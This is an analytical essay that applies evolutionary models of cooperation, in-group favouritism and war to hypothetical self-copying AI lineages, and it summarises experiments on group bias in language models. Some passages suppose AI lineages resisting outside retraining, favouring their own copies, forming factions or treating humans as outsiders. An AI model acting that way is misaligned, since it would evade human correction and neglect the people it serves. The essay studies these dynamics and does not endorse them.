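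Wang and Wu identify two motives that do at least as well as any rival in every such game, as long as agents can see each other's types. One is to insist on the largest possible total and then take as much of it as possible. The other, which they call parochialism, is to care about the joint payoff, but only with partners of one's own type. When types are hidden, the first motive can do worse than a rival, while the second keeps its advantage. Parochial agents care about each other's payoffs but place no value on the outcome of dealing with anyone else.

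*Contractualist Moral Cognition* describes a theory by André and colleagues that the pressure to find partners shaped human morality more generally. On this theory, people need others not to regret having cooperated with them, so they evolved a moral sense for weighing quick gains against damage to their reputation and finding the terms that benefit both partners most. This gives people a reason to be fair to anyone who might become a partner, but the calculation leaves out beings that can't.

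### Homo moralis

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which motives survive when agents can't see each other's. They allowed almost any motive to compete, and the one that proved stable was a mixture of selfishness and a kind of morality:

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) · w(x, y) + κ · w(x, x)

Here x is what the agent does, y is what its partner does, and w(x, y) is the agent's own payoff. The second term, w(x, x), is the payoff the agent would get if its partner also did x. The number κ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's degree of morality. An agent with κ = 0 is selfish, while one with κ = 1 does whatever would serve it best if everyone did the same, which resembles Immanuel Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could will to be universal laws.

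The stable value of κ equals the degree of assortment, r. Assortment is the tendency of agents to meet their own type more often than they would by chance, and r is the probability that a rare newcomer's partner is of the same type. If established agents do x, a newcomer that does z averages (1 − r) · w(z, x) + r · w(z, z). Established agents with κ = r already choose the action that maximizes this sum, so a newcomer that acts differently can only do worse.

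In the helping game, helping lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. Whatever the partner does, helping changes the agent's score by 3κ − 1, so the agent helps if κ is more than 1/3. If r is 1/2, the stable κ is also 1/2, everyone helps, and each agent gets 2. A newcomer that never helps meets a helper half the time and gets 3, and the other half it meets its own kind and gets 0. It averages 1.5, less than the helpers' 2, so it dies out. If r is 1/5, the same newcomer averages 2.4, so it spreads and helping disappears.

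Homo moralis does not care about its partner and would be unmoved to learn that its partner was suffering. In the lecture *Evolutionary Foundations of Morality and Altruism*, Alger (2022) called it "kind of selfish", because the only payoff it considers is its own, real or imagined. It can still behave better than an altruist. An altruist who realises that one vote won't change a large election may stay at home, whereas Homo moralis votes as if its choice settled what everyone does.

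The w(x, x) term also gives little protection to beings who couldn't do the same in return, because the model assumes that both sides have the same options, and a pig can't put a farmer in a crate. The model could be adapted by asking how the farmer would fare if he had been equally likely to be the pig. But farmers run no risk of becoming pigs, just as AI descendants would run no risk of becoming human.

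Among agents with the same options, Homo moralis treats everyone alike, but only because it can't tell who shares its type. In the example with r = 1/2, it helps strangers as much as copies. A newcomer that could recognise its own type and helped nobody else would get 2 when it met its own type and 3 when it met a helper. Its average would be 2.5, compared with the helpers' 2, so it would displace Homo moralis.

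The degree of assortment, r, among AI descendants would depend on how they are deployed. If a company runs thousands of copies of one model that deal mostly with each other, r is close to 1. In an open market where any agent may meet any other, r is close to 0 and Homo moralis is almost entirely selfish. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) similarly argues that if markets match people less assortatively than business partnerships do, we should expect less morality in markets.

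Concern for the partner can return when a model separates everyday payoffs from reproductive success. In work with Laurent Lehmann, which Alger described in the same lecture, she and Weibull assumed that everyday payoffs affect reproduction only slightly. The stable motive then includes the partner's actual payoff as well as the Kantian term. The weight on that payoff can be positive (altruism) or negative (spite), depending on whether an agent gains or loses when its neighbours do well.

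### Rules and reasons that reach too far

Concern might also spread further than selection strictly favours. An agent with limited computing power can't work out in every deal whether it would get away with cheating, so it follows a rule such as "don't steal", which sums up how such deals usually go. It then obeys the rule even when stealing would be safe, including when the victim could never retaliate.

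Suppose one deal in a hundred offers a safe chance to gain 3 units by cheating, and an agent must examine all hundred to find it. If examining each deal uses 0.05 units, the search uses 5, and an agent that follows a rule of honesty does better. At 0.01 units per deal, the search uses 1, and the agent that calculates gains 2 more than the honest one. The honest rule therefore does better only when examining a deal uses more than 0.03 units. Simple rules can also be too narrow. "Avoid strangers" takes as little thought as "don't steal", but it would exclude many beings that a careful calculation would include.

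Singer argues that reasoning extends people's concern beyond their own group. Our ancestors lived in groups and restrained themselves towards one another before they could reason, so he thinks ethics began in habits rather than an agreement. Once people could argue, anyone who took more than his share had to give a reason that the others could accept from their own position, and "it's good for me" wouldn't persuade them. After he admitted that his interests counted for no more than those of other members, someone could ask why the group's interests should count for more than those of other groups. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator because people who step onto it can't tell beforehand where it will take them.

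The argument works less well if a speaker only has to satisfy his own group, since members may accept "because they aren't one of us" as a reason. People extend their concern beyond the group only if the inconsistency bothers them or if they have to answer to outsiders. Singer cites the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who studied American attitudes to race in 1944 and believed that greater mobility, wider communication and public discussion were already changing those attitudes.

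Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer tested whether reasons change behaviour towards animals, who can't repay anyone. In a study published in 2020, they assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to a session on either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. The students read an article, could watch a video, and had a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others. The researchers also had campus food receipts for nearly 500 of the students. Among purchases of about $5 or more, the share that included meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the other.

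A follow-up with 730 students had similar results. Agreement rose from 37 to 54 per cent after the class, and meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of purchases among the 113 students whose receipts the researchers could get. Meat's share of purchases didn't change in a comparison group that had not taken the class. This comparison is weaker than the first study's because the researchers didn't randomly assign students to the class.

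A drop of seven percentage points is a lot for about an hour of discussion and some reading. But the receipts cover only weeks, and skipping a burger doesn't put a student at a competitive disadvantage. The evidence from professional ethicists is less encouraging. When Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors, about 60 per cent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, against about 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Yet the ethicists did not clearly differ from the other professors in whether they reported eating meat at their last evening meal.

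### Whether selection would remove the excess

One objection is that selection should remove concern that extends too far, because it uses resources and brings nothing back. Better calculation should speed this up, since a more capable agent can tell more precisely when concern benefits it. Even concern within families can shrink in harsh environments. Alger and Weibull modelled two farming siblings who choose how hard to work and may share food after a bad harvest. The stable weight on a sibling's success was close to 0.5 in generous environments, about what biologists would expect from shared genes, but about 0.2 in the harshest.

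Singer has replied that selection favoured reasoning because it helped our ancestors solve practical problems, and that the same ability lets a person see that a stranger's pain matters as much as his own. Selection would have trouble removing one use without damaging the other. This is a good argument that the understanding would survive, but people often act against what they know is right, and the survey of ethicists suggests that ethicists do too. An AI system might likewise write an excellent essay on the suffering of pigs and still order crates to confine them.

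Another reply is that a cheat has to predict whether others will notice, and this may be as hard as before if the others have also become more capable. Honest rules could then remain worthwhile among equals, however much computing power they have. But this doesn't help the weak, because a powerful agent could easily predict what a pig would do about its treatment, and perhaps what a person would do.

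Calculating whether to cooperate may also put partners off. In 2016 Jillian Jordan, Moshe Hoffman, Martin Nowak and David Rand reported experiments in which people placed more trust in those who agreed to help without first checking what it would cost, and those helpers were in fact more trustworthy. Agents that could inspect each other would notice a partner that worked out the profit from betrayal before every deal, and they might avoid it. But they would have a reason to avoid agents that exploit the powerless only if this predicted how those agents treat their equals. It may well do so among people, since human kindness is a fairly broad trait, but it need not among agents whose designers, or whose own edits, have given them one set of motives for partners and another for everyone else.

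## Group markers and loyalty to one's own kind

Selection can produce agents with one set of motives for their own kind and another for everyone else, without anyone designing them that way. This can happen even among agents that never fight, never choose their partners and remember no past deals, as long as helpers have some way of directing most of their help to other helpers.

### Hamilton's rule

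In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained why animals make sacrifices for their relatives. A gene that leads a bird to feed its sister's chicks costs the bird some chicks of its own, but the sister may carry the same gene and pass it on to the extra chicks she raises. Selection favours helping when

rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is how closely the two are related. Full siblings have an r of 1/2 and first cousins 1/8. An animal that gives up one offspring must therefore bring a sibling more than two, or a cousin more than eight.

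What matters for r is the trait for helping, and how much likelier the recipient is to have it than an average member of the population. If a share p of the population has the trait, and the recipient has it with probability P, then

r = (P − p)/(1 − p)

Suppose half the population are helpers. A stranger met at random has a 50 per cent chance of being a helper, so r is zero and selection opposes helping, however much the stranger would gain. If some clue raises that chance to 80 per cent, r is 0.6, and selection favours helping once b is more than about 1.7 times c.

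An exact copy of a program shares its traits, so their relatedness (r) is 1 and selection favours any help that benefits the copy more than it harms the helper. Copies of an AI system could evolve to make greater sacrifices for one another than siblings do. The closest comparison may be the cells of a body, most of which support the few that become eggs or sperm. But general resemblance is a poor guide to r. Two models that a developer adapted from the same base may share nearly all their parameters and still differ in whom they help, and for that trait they are no more related than strangers.

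Hamilton's rule describes behaviour, not motives. Parents help their young largely out of love, but copies of an AI system may not need affection to help one another. An agent that wants to eradicate malaria has a reason to lend computing time to its copy, because the copy will use it to fight malaria too. Such an agent could care about every person on earth and still favour its copies over all other programs, so loyalty among copies is weak evidence of a narrow moral circle.

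### Tags and impostors

An agent usually can't see a stranger's genes or code, so it has to rely on something visible. Hamilton noted that a gene could in theory cause a visible feature and also make its carriers help anyone else with that feature. The biologist Richard Dawkins later imagined the feature as a green beard. Red fire ants are close to a real example, since workers detect and kill queens that lack a particular gene.

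A mutant that grows the green beard but never helps gets help from its bearded neighbours without giving any, so it leaves more offspring than the helpers do. As these impostors multiply, the beard becomes worse evidence that its wearer is a helper, r falls, and eventually helping the bearded does helpers more harm than good. Tags sustain cooperation only while few agents can have the tag without the helpful trait.

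An AI descendant's tag might be a model's name, a phrase or a digital signature. A name in a message header is easy to fake. A digital signature is much harder to forge, but it only proves which company vouches for an agent. The company may have retrained the agent since its partners last dealt with it.

### Hammond and Axelrod's grid

Helpers can also find one another by staying where they were born. In 2006 Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod published a simulation that combined tags with location. It starts with an empty 50-by-50 grid whose edges wrap around. Each agent inherits one of four colours, a rule for whether to help neighbours of its own colour, and a rule for whether to help neighbours of other colours. The two rules give four possible strategies.

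| Strategy | Helps its own colour | Helps other colours | Average share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | yes | no | 75% |
| Humanitarian | yes | yes | 15% |
| Selfish | no | no | 8% |
| Traitorous | no | yes | 2% |

In every cycle, one agent with random traits arrives in a random empty cell. Each agent starts the cycle with a 0.12 chance of reproducing, then decides whether to help each of its up to four neighbours. Helping a neighbour lowers the agent's own chance by 0.01 and raises the neighbour's by 0.03 for that cycle. An agent that reproduces places a copy in an empty cell next to it, and each of the copy's traits has a 0.5 per cent chance of mutating. Each agent then has a 10 per cent chance of dying. Agents have no memory, never move and cannot attack one another.

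The shares in the table are averages over the last 100 of 2,000 cycles. They changed little when Hammond and Axelrod doubled or halved the size of the grid, the number of colours or the amount by which helping lowers an agent's chance of reproducing.

Cooperation arises in this model because copies settle beside their parents, so an agent's neighbours are often its relatives. Kaznatcheev and Shultz (2011) found that the ability to tell groups apart by colour can help maintain cooperation in such a model but cannot create it.

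### Why universal cooperators lose at the borders

Later runs of the simulation indicate that humanitarians lose because ethnocentric agents displace them, not because selfish agents take advantage of them. When the experimenters left ethnocentric agents out, the grid ended up with an average of 1,368 humanitarians, 115 selfish agents and 150 traitors. When they left humanitarians out instead, ethnocentric agents did about equally well, with 1,395.

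An agent at the edge of a cluster might have three neighbours of its own colour, all exchanging help with it, and one neighbour of another colour. Exchanging help with the three insiders raises its chance of reproducing from 0.12 to 0.18. If the agents on both sides of the border are humanitarian, they also help each other, and each has a chance of 0.20. If both are ethnocentric, each stays at 0.18. If one is humanitarian and the other ethnocentric, the humanitarian has a chance of 0.17 and the ethnocentric agent 0.21, so the ethnocentric agent is more likely to fill a cell that falls empty between them.

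Humanitarian and ethnocentric agents behave identically inside a cluster of one colour, so selection favours neither until clusters of different colours meet. In 50 reruns of the simulation, humanitarians took an early lead in 16 worlds, ethnocentric agents led early in another 16, and the two were close in the remaining 18. The grid filled up after about 300 cycles, and from then on ethnocentric agents pulled ahead in every world. When the first twenty arrivals were all humanitarian, that strategy started strongly, but ethnocentric agents still dominated by about the same time.

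If this carries over to AI descendants, impartial behaviour while hardware is plentiful would be poor evidence of how they will behave once every chip has an owner. The people who build the first generation might give it the values they wanted, but those values might last only as long as the expansion does.

The winning strategy, ethnocentrism, does not support the largest population. A grid with only ethnocentric agents supported an average of 1,615 agents, about 5 per cent fewer than the 1,707 on a grid with only humanitarians. Ethnocentric agents decline to help outsiders but are not hostile to them. Parochial altruism, which combines sacrifice for the group with hostility to outsiders, also needs some form of conflict.

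### Settings that change the result

*The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, a reanalysis of Hammond and Axelrod's model, shows that their findings are sensitive to its geographical assumptions and that more cooperation evolves when the groups are removed altogether. Without group colours, agents can't help some neighbours and refuse others based on group. Only agents that refuse everybody can then exploit others, and they do badly because they live next to their own uncooperative copies.

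Soham De, Michele Gelfand and colleagues reported in 2015 that ethnocentrism diminishes in simulations of this kind as agents become more mobile. But mobility also breaks up the clusters that protect cooperation. In models where agents mix freely, tag-based cooperation evolves only with many tags and under restrictive assumptions about mutation. AI systems trading in an open market would be closer to those models than to the grid.

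The most important assumption for AI descendants is that an agent knows only a neighbour's colour. A fifth strategy could be added that helps any neighbour that would help it in return. When an agent using this strategy borders an ethnocentric agent of another colour, neither helps and each has a reproductive chance of 0.18. When it borders an agent of another colour that uses the same strategy, both help and each has a chance of 0.20, which two ethnocentric agents on opposite sides of a border never reach. Ethnocentric agents would still gain more from exploiting humanitarians, but only until the humanitarians died out.

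Agents that can read one another's code, or check a reliable reputation, could follow this fifth strategy. Colour would then be a crude substitute for information they already have. Cooperation would extend across groups, but still only to those able to return the help.

### Favouritism in people

People favour their own group even when membership means almost nothing. In experiments the psychologist Henri Tajfel described in 1970, schoolboys gave more money to boys who had supposedly misjudged a number of dots in the same direction as they had. Psychologists call a group like this a minimal group, and hundreds of later experiments have used the same or a similar method.

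In a 2014 meta-analysis of experiments on cooperation, Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu found that people cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders, by a modest 0.32 standard deviations on average. If cooperation follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen decision about an insider would be more generous than one about an outsider roughly 59% of the time.

The gap was 0.19 in games where one person divides a sum and the other has no say, and 0.42 in games where each player's earnings depend on the other's choice. The simplest explanation is that people expect insiders to cooperate and therefore cooperate first. If so, more than half of the larger gap would reflect trust that insiders will return a favour, and only the remainder could reflect greater concern for them. The meta-analysis also found that people discriminated by favouring insiders, not by treating outsiders worse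 than neutral strangers.

A 2021 study by Angelo Romano and colleagues looked for the same tendency towards fellow citizens among 18,411 people in 42 nations. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma with someone from their own country, someone from another country or someone whose nationality they didn't know. People cooperated more with compatriots, whether their decisions were public or private, and the difference was similar across countries.

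A pattern found in 42 nations suggests an evolved disposition, though people in all of them also learn national loyalty from schools, flags and football teams. Nations are far too young for genetic selection to have built an attachment to them in particular. But selection could have built a readiness to treat some marker as a sign of one's own kind, with culture supplying the marker. If so, the disposition that limits people's loyalties also lets them grow, since a person can learn to count anyone with the same passport, or in principle anyone at all, as an insider.

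### Closed communities with many children

A closed group can also grow faster than an open one without exploiting it, by having more children and keeping them in the group. The economist Robin Hanson suggested on his blog Overcoming Bias that our civilisation "might fall to be replaced by insular fertile subcultures like the Amish". He argues that selection between cultures has weakened, so mainstream values have drifted in ways that don't sustain the societies that hold them.

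Hanson presents this as a possibility, and the Amish are still a tiny minority, but they are growing quickly. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College estimated that about 178,000 Amish lived in North America in 2000 and about 400,000 in 2024. At that rate, their population doubles about every twenty years and would match the present population of the United States in about two centuries. Growth rates rarely last that long, and this one could slow as farmland becomes scarce and more young people take outside jobs.

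Closure helps a community grow by keeping its children in it. If couples have six children each and 85 per cent of them stay, the community grows about two and a half times larger each generation. If only a third stay, it doesn't grow at all. In Price's equation, high fertility produces selection, and closure limits losses in transmission. An AI lineage could do both by copying itself often and refusing to let outsiders retrain it.

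By contrast, Christianity and Islam grew largely by taking in outsiders, and each now has more than a billion members. An open AI lineage might grow similarly if it were useful enough that people and other systems adopted its methods, but absorbing newcomers could change its values.

A group can be closed to outside influence and still care about outsiders. In 2006, after a gunman killed five Amish girls at a school in Pennsylvania, members of their community went to comfort his family. A closed lineage of AI descendants could likewise faithfully preserve concern for outsiders, if it had that concern to begin with. Closure preserves the founders' values, good or bad, as long as those values don't put the group at a competitive disadvantage.

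### Group labels and language models

Experiments on language models test whether present AI systems already have dispositions of this kind. Several studies had reported that a group label alone produced strong favouritism, but they asked each model to divide points between two others, with nothing at stake for itself. Chen ran that version and one in which the model could keep points. With only the label to go on, GPT-4.1 mini gave its own group 6.2 more points out of ten than the other group when it could not keep any, and 1.8 more when it could. Twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models showed a gap of more than 3 points in the first version, and all twelve gaps shrank in the second.

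The wording of the task accounted for some of the original effect. In Chen's tests, deleting the sentence that told the model it would receive nothing either way cut the share of ten-to-zero splits from over half to a quarter. When a model has nothing to gain or lose, choosing between two labelled strangers seems to prompt it to play the part of a loyal team member.

When agents had to give up something of their own to help others, what they had seen mattered more than the label. Ten rounds of shared history increased favouritism by about 3.5 to 8 points in eleven of the fifteen models. The effect grew with the number of rounds and then levelled off. Agents that had watched members of their group favour one another also favoured newcomers who had the same label but no record.

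Chen then replaced the real histories with scripted ones to find out what the agents were learning. When the script had everyone splitting points equally, favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 points on every OpenAI model. When it had the agent's own group favouring the other group, the gap reversed on all fifteen models. GPT-5.6 Terra favoured its own group by 9 points after a history in which each group favoured itself, and favoured the other group by 9 points after the reversed script. The reversal shows that the agents' favouritism was not a fixed loyalty to their own kind.

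Three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, split their points almost evenly after live rounds. Astra did so in 590 of 592 replies, but its fairness depended on the history it saw. It opened every game with an equal split, so the history it later consulted was also equal. Given a scripted history in which each group favoured itself, Astra favoured its own group by 5.6 points and Sonnet 5.5 by 5.7. Opus 5.5 did so by only 0.8, but when its group had been generous to the other side, it copied that and favoured the outsiders by 3.2 points.

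Astra also gave other agents' behaviour far more weight than its own. Its preference was 0.2 points when Chen showed it only its own scripted acts of favouritism, but 5.0 points when it saw only the acts of others. A few Astra agents in a population full of partisans would therefore probably become partisan, whereas Opus agents probably would not.

The agents' loyalty was also easy to redirect. After an agent changed groups, fourteen of the fifteen OpenAI models favoured strangers with the new label over strangers with the old one. When members of an agent's own group singled it out for mistreatment, most models gave little even to uninvolved members, keeping 8 or 9 of every ten points. When the rest of the group publicly reprimanded the culprits, the victim's attachment recovered more than it did after an apology or the return of the points. Hammond and Axelrod's ethnocentric agents, by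 contrast, help agents of their own colour regardless of how those agents treat them.

These results vary with the prompt, especially on weaker models. Rewriting the task in plain prose removed the history effect on GPT-4.1 mini. Chen makes the strong claim about history for only nine models. The Claude tests were smaller and left out Anthropic's most capable model.

### When the other group is human

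An agent that treats other AI systems as its own kind might treat people as outsiders. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 agents into two groups and had them allocate points by choosing one of thirteen options. Option 7 was roughly neutral, and lower numbers gave more points to the agent's own group and fewer to the other. When agents divided points between two members of the same group, their average choice was close to 7. When they divided points between an insider and an outsider, the average was 4.7 if the outsider lost two points for each point the insider gained, and 2.8 if the outsider lost only half a point.

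When Wang and colleagues told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, the favouritism disappeared, and average choices stayed between 6.7 and 7.0. They suggest that the models have learned a norm of fairness to people which overrides an underlying bias. The bias returned after the researchers tampered with the agents' beliefs about whether the others were human. Such a norm protects people only if agents can recognise them as human, so people who deal with AI systems through software representatives might lose its protection by accident.

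The agents gave up nothing in making the allocations, so, given Chen's results, the size of the bias among agents is probably exaggerated. Their fair treatment of people is harder to interpret. It may reflect real concern, or training that penalises any appearance of bias against humans, and a choice between two strangers that involves no sacrifice can't distinguish these explanations.

### Factions among mixed models

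Group labels can harm cooperation even when nobody gains from favouritism. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had 9 to 25 agents play games in which the whole group succeeded or failed together. The agents came from up to five families of open-weight models, which anyone can download. In one game they had to elect a leader by a three-quarters majority, and in another they voted to remove members until only a few remained. Each agent could message two others per round.

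When agents could see which family each member belonged to, they split into factions along family lines in every experiment, but no such factions appeared when this information was hidden. When the researchers shuffled the family names so that each agent carried a false one, the factions followed the false names. Factions also formed around colours such as teal and maroon. In strictly cooperative tasks, groups with visible labels used 55 per cent more tokens (the units of text that models process) than groups without them. The labelled groups succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the unlabelled groups.

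Such loyalty would not survive long under Hamilton's rule. A shuffled name carries no information about how its bearer behaves, so r is zero and any sacrifice for a namesake is wasted. Selection would favour agents that ignored such labels or learned to check them. Del Giudice and colleagues tested only fairly small, open models, so newer systems may already do better.

Favouritism can affect what agents believe as well as whom they help. In *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents with assigned personalities accepted wrong answers much more often from peers with similar personalities than from peers with dissimilar ones. Removing the personality descriptions removed most of the difference. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, all well behind the current frontier.

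### Trained dispositions and selection over generations

Selection first requires variation, and models clearly vary in how they treat groups. Chen's results also show a form of inheritance that doesn't require copying weights. An agent that joins a group and reads its log tends to adopt the group's conduct, so a norm can outlast every agent that started it. Developers could use this to establish fair conduct early, but a hostile or careless group could establish favouritism the same way.

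These experiments, like Chen's tests of generosity, did not measure whether the behaviour helps an agent spread. The token counts in Del Giudice's experiment come closest to a measure of fitness, and they suggest that favouritism is a disadvantage. A company that paid 55 per cent more for a team that failed more often would want to replace it. But it could also hide the group labels, which is cheaper. The team would then work well, so the company would have no reason to change the models, and the tendency to form factions would pass unnoticed to their successors.

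Favouritism also harms different agents when groups compete for something scarce. In Del Giudice's games, factions harm the whole team, while at a border in Hammond and Axelrod's grid, the outsider loses and the ethnocentric agent gains. One of Chen's results suggests that scarcity strengthens favouritism in models too. When groups began with unequal wealth, GPT-4.1 agents in the poorest group favoured their own by 5.5 points and those in the richest by 1.2. Poverty in the experiment was only a number in a prompt, though, so the agents may have been imitating how poor people behave.

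A proper test would put language models into something like Hammond and Axelrod's world. Agents would need to earn the computing time they run on, copy themselves in proportion to their earnings, and pass on their instructions or weights with small changes. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes's donor game passed strategies from one generation to the next but had no group labels. The experiment would also have to continue after the hardware was full, because the humanitarians in Hammond and Axelrod's simulation began to lose once the grid was full.

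## Conflict between groups: larger alliances and hostility to outsiders

The ethnocentric agents on Hammond and Axelrod's grid refuse to help outsiders but can't attack them. Once groups can fight, selection can favour parochial altruism, which combines altruism toward one's own group with hostility to outsiders. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, modelled how this combination could have evolved among early humans, even though altruism and hostility each put a person at a disadvantage.

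### Why loyalty and hostility spread together

Each person in the model inherits two traits, one for altruism and one for parochialism, which here means hostility to other groups. The traits combine into four types.

| Type | Contributes to the group | Trades with outsiders | Fights for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant non-altruist | no | yes | no |
| Tolerant altruist | yes | yes | no |
| Parochial non-altruist | no | no | no |
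| Parochial altruist | yes | no | yes |

In the model, people live in groups of 26. An altruist gives up 0.01 units to produce 0.02 for the group, but all 26 members share it, so less than 0.001 comes back to her. When two groups meet peacefully, a tolerant person gains 0.001 from each tolerant member of the other group, and a parochial person gains nothing. Tolerant non-altruists therefore leave the most children in any group at peace. Parochial non-altruists don't help their group, because they give up trade but won't risk their lives in a war. Tolerant altruists make their group richer, but group size is fixed, so a rich group leaves no more children than a poor one.

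War changes the outcome. Groups meet in pairs every generation, and the chance of a peaceful meeting is the tolerant share of one group multiplied by the tolerant share of the other. If half of each group is tolerant, a meeting has a three in four chance of turning hostile. If one group is entirely parochial, every meeting turns hostile, however tolerant the other group is.

A hostile meeting leads to war with a probability equal to the gap between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists. If the shares are 60 and 40 per cent, war breaks out 20 per cent of the time. The stronger group wins 60 per cent of these wars, and the rest are draws. Each fighter on either side has a 14 per cent chance of dying, and if the weaker group loses, half of its survivors die too. The winners' children replace the dead.

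A parochial altruist would leave more children if he switched to another type, even counting his share of the gains from any victory. Parochial altruism still spreads because evenly matched groups avoid war. Parochial altruists therefore mostly fight groups that have fewer of them, and the children who fill the places emptied by war come mostly from groups with more parochial altruists.

Choi and Bowles simulated 20 groups for 50,000 generations, with a quarter of each group migrating every generation. Everyone began as a tolerant non-altruist, according to *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007). The population spent most of its time near one of two states. In the peaceful state, parochial altruists made up about 4 per cent of people, and 24 per cent of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, they made up two thirds of people, and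 three quarters of meetings were hostile. Chance events occasionally tipped the population from either state to the other, and the move to the warlike state could take fewer than 200 generations. Two hundred generations is about 5,000 years for humans, but less than seven months for software that copies itself once a day.

In this model, wars were most frequent when parochial altruists made up between 40 and 70 per cent of the population. Above that, most groups were too evenly matched to fight. Tolerant altruists, who are generous to their own group and friendly to outsiders, were rare both when people traded with outsiders and did little for their neighbours, and when they hated outsiders and were willing to die for their neighbours.

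The result depends partly on which types of people the model includes. The model leaves out people who trade with outsiders but fight if attacked. A group of such people would gain from peaceful meetings and deter attackers, so it might do better than either of the usual winners.

### How much war the model needs

In the warlike state, about 3.6 per cent of the population died in war each generation. Bowles had earlier estimated from archaeology and studies of foraging peoples that the rate among early humans was more than three times as high.

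Other researchers think such estimates exaggerate ancestral war. In 2013 the anthropologists Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined records of 148 lethal attacks in 21 societies of mobile foragers. In more than half, the killer acted alone, and almost two thirds arose from accidents, family disputes, executions within the group or personal motives such as rivalry over a woman. Modern foragers may be a poor guide to the distant past, since many live on land that nobody else wanted. But even if two thirds of the deaths in Bowles's estimate had nothing to do with war, the remaining rate would be roughly what the model produces. So the criticism weakens the case for the model but does not refute it.

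Choi and Bowles showed that a warlike disposition could have evolved alongside altruism, not that it did. They point out that nobody has found genes for altruism or parochialism, and that teaching and experience can easily redirect or override human parochialism.

Lineages of AI descendants might need much less war to reach the same result. In the model, selfish members of a group leave more children than altruists, which holds altruism back. A group of exact copies would have no selfish members to outreproduce the altruists, so nothing within the group would counteract selection between groups. But war deaths and parochial altruists both became less common in the model with larger groups and more migration, because groups then differed less from each other. Retraining rival systems on one another's outputs might have a similar effect.

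### Larger alliances

Larger groups also have an advantage in war, which can widen the scope of cooperation. During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester published an equation for battles in which every fighter can aim at every opponent. By this equation, if 2,000 fighters face 1,000 equally skilled opponents, the larger side destroys the smaller one and has √(2,000² − 1,000²), or about 1,730, fighters left. Two villages with 1,000 fighters each would have an even chance against a third village of the same size if they fought it separately, but together they would win with only about 270 losses.

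Peter Turchin argued in *Ultrasociety* (2016) that this pressure, over ten thousand years of war, turned small bands into states of millions. In 2013 he and three colleagues simulated the spread of large states across Africa and Eurasia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. In the simulation, war spread costly institutions that held large societies together, and horse-based weapons made war more intense. The simulation accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation in where large states had appeared. This is good evidence that war helped states grow, but not of how their citizens felt about one another.

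Choi and Bowles's results suggest that selection for loyalty weakens as groups grow, so a large state can't rely on it. States can raise armies through pay, conscription and punishment, none of which requires soldiers to care about the people they defend. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on a large scale against Germany, but became enemies within a few years of defeating it.

Sometimes a war raises the standing of people in the alliance who contribute to it and lowers the standing of those who refuse. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30, partly in recognition of their contribution to the war. The same law took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years.

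By the same logic, an alliance of AI descendants would have reason to include people if they added strength or if a rival would otherwise recruit them. It would have no reason to include pigs, because their allegiance has no military value.

### An alliance without enemies

If one alliance took in everyone who could fight, it would have no rivals left. In Choi and Bowles's model, hostility would then bring no benefit, and neither would altruism, since no group could gain by being more loyal than another. Altruists would still be at a disadvantage within the group, so altruism would slowly disappear.

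In an earlier book on empires, Turchin similarly thought that solidarity grows on dangerous frontiers and decays in the safe interior, until the empire breaks up. Kling reviewed that book in *Does War Improve Cooperation?* and worried that if peace abroad weakens the bonds that prevent conflict at home, people may never manage to cooperate peacefully in everything. In *Enlightened Tribalism*, Faria, Anomaly and Willy (2024) state as a general rule that less competition between groups brings more selfishness within them.

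However, an alliance can outlast its enemy. NATO had 16 members when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 and 19 by 1999. Courts and police can also deter selfishness without any outside threat, and AI descendants might enforce rules on each other more thoroughly than people can. A universal alliance might keep its members cooperating for a long time. But its members would cooperate because cheating left them worse off, and the alliance would have no need to look after anyone who couldn't cheat it.

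### What war does to people who live through it

Researchers have measured how war changes people's behaviour, though only over years, not generations. In *Can War Foster Cooperation?*, Bauer, Blattman and colleagues (2016) reanalysed data from 16 studies of war in countries including Sierra Leone, Uganda, Burundi, Nepal and Georgia. Overall, people who were more exposed to violence were slightly more cooperative than their less-exposed neighbours, by 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations. In experimental games, the gap was about 0.25 when they played with members of their own village, class or ethnic group. With outsiders it was 0.04, a difference that could easily be due to chance and was measured in only four sets of results.

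Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Sierra Leone, where a civil war killed more than 50,000 civilians between 1991 and 2002. Eight years after it ended, experimenters asked people to divide rewards between themselves and an anonymous partner. Direct victims were 23 percentage points less likely than non-victims to choose selfishly when the partner came from their own village, but no less likely when the partner came from a distant one. In another study there, young street footballers who had seen more violence gave more to their teammates but not to their opponents, and they received more yellow and red cards.

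In these games, war therefore seems to make people kinder to insiders but no harsher to outsiders. Outsiders still lose out whenever people have to choose between the two. If a village gives its own members more of a fixed supply of rice, less is left for anyone else.

It matters whom people count as insiders. In Tajikistan's civil war, neighbours often fought neighbours. More than a decade later, people who had suffered more violence trusted anonymous partners from their own village less, especially where the opposing sides lived close together. They still joined more local groups, perhaps because they could choose whom they met there.

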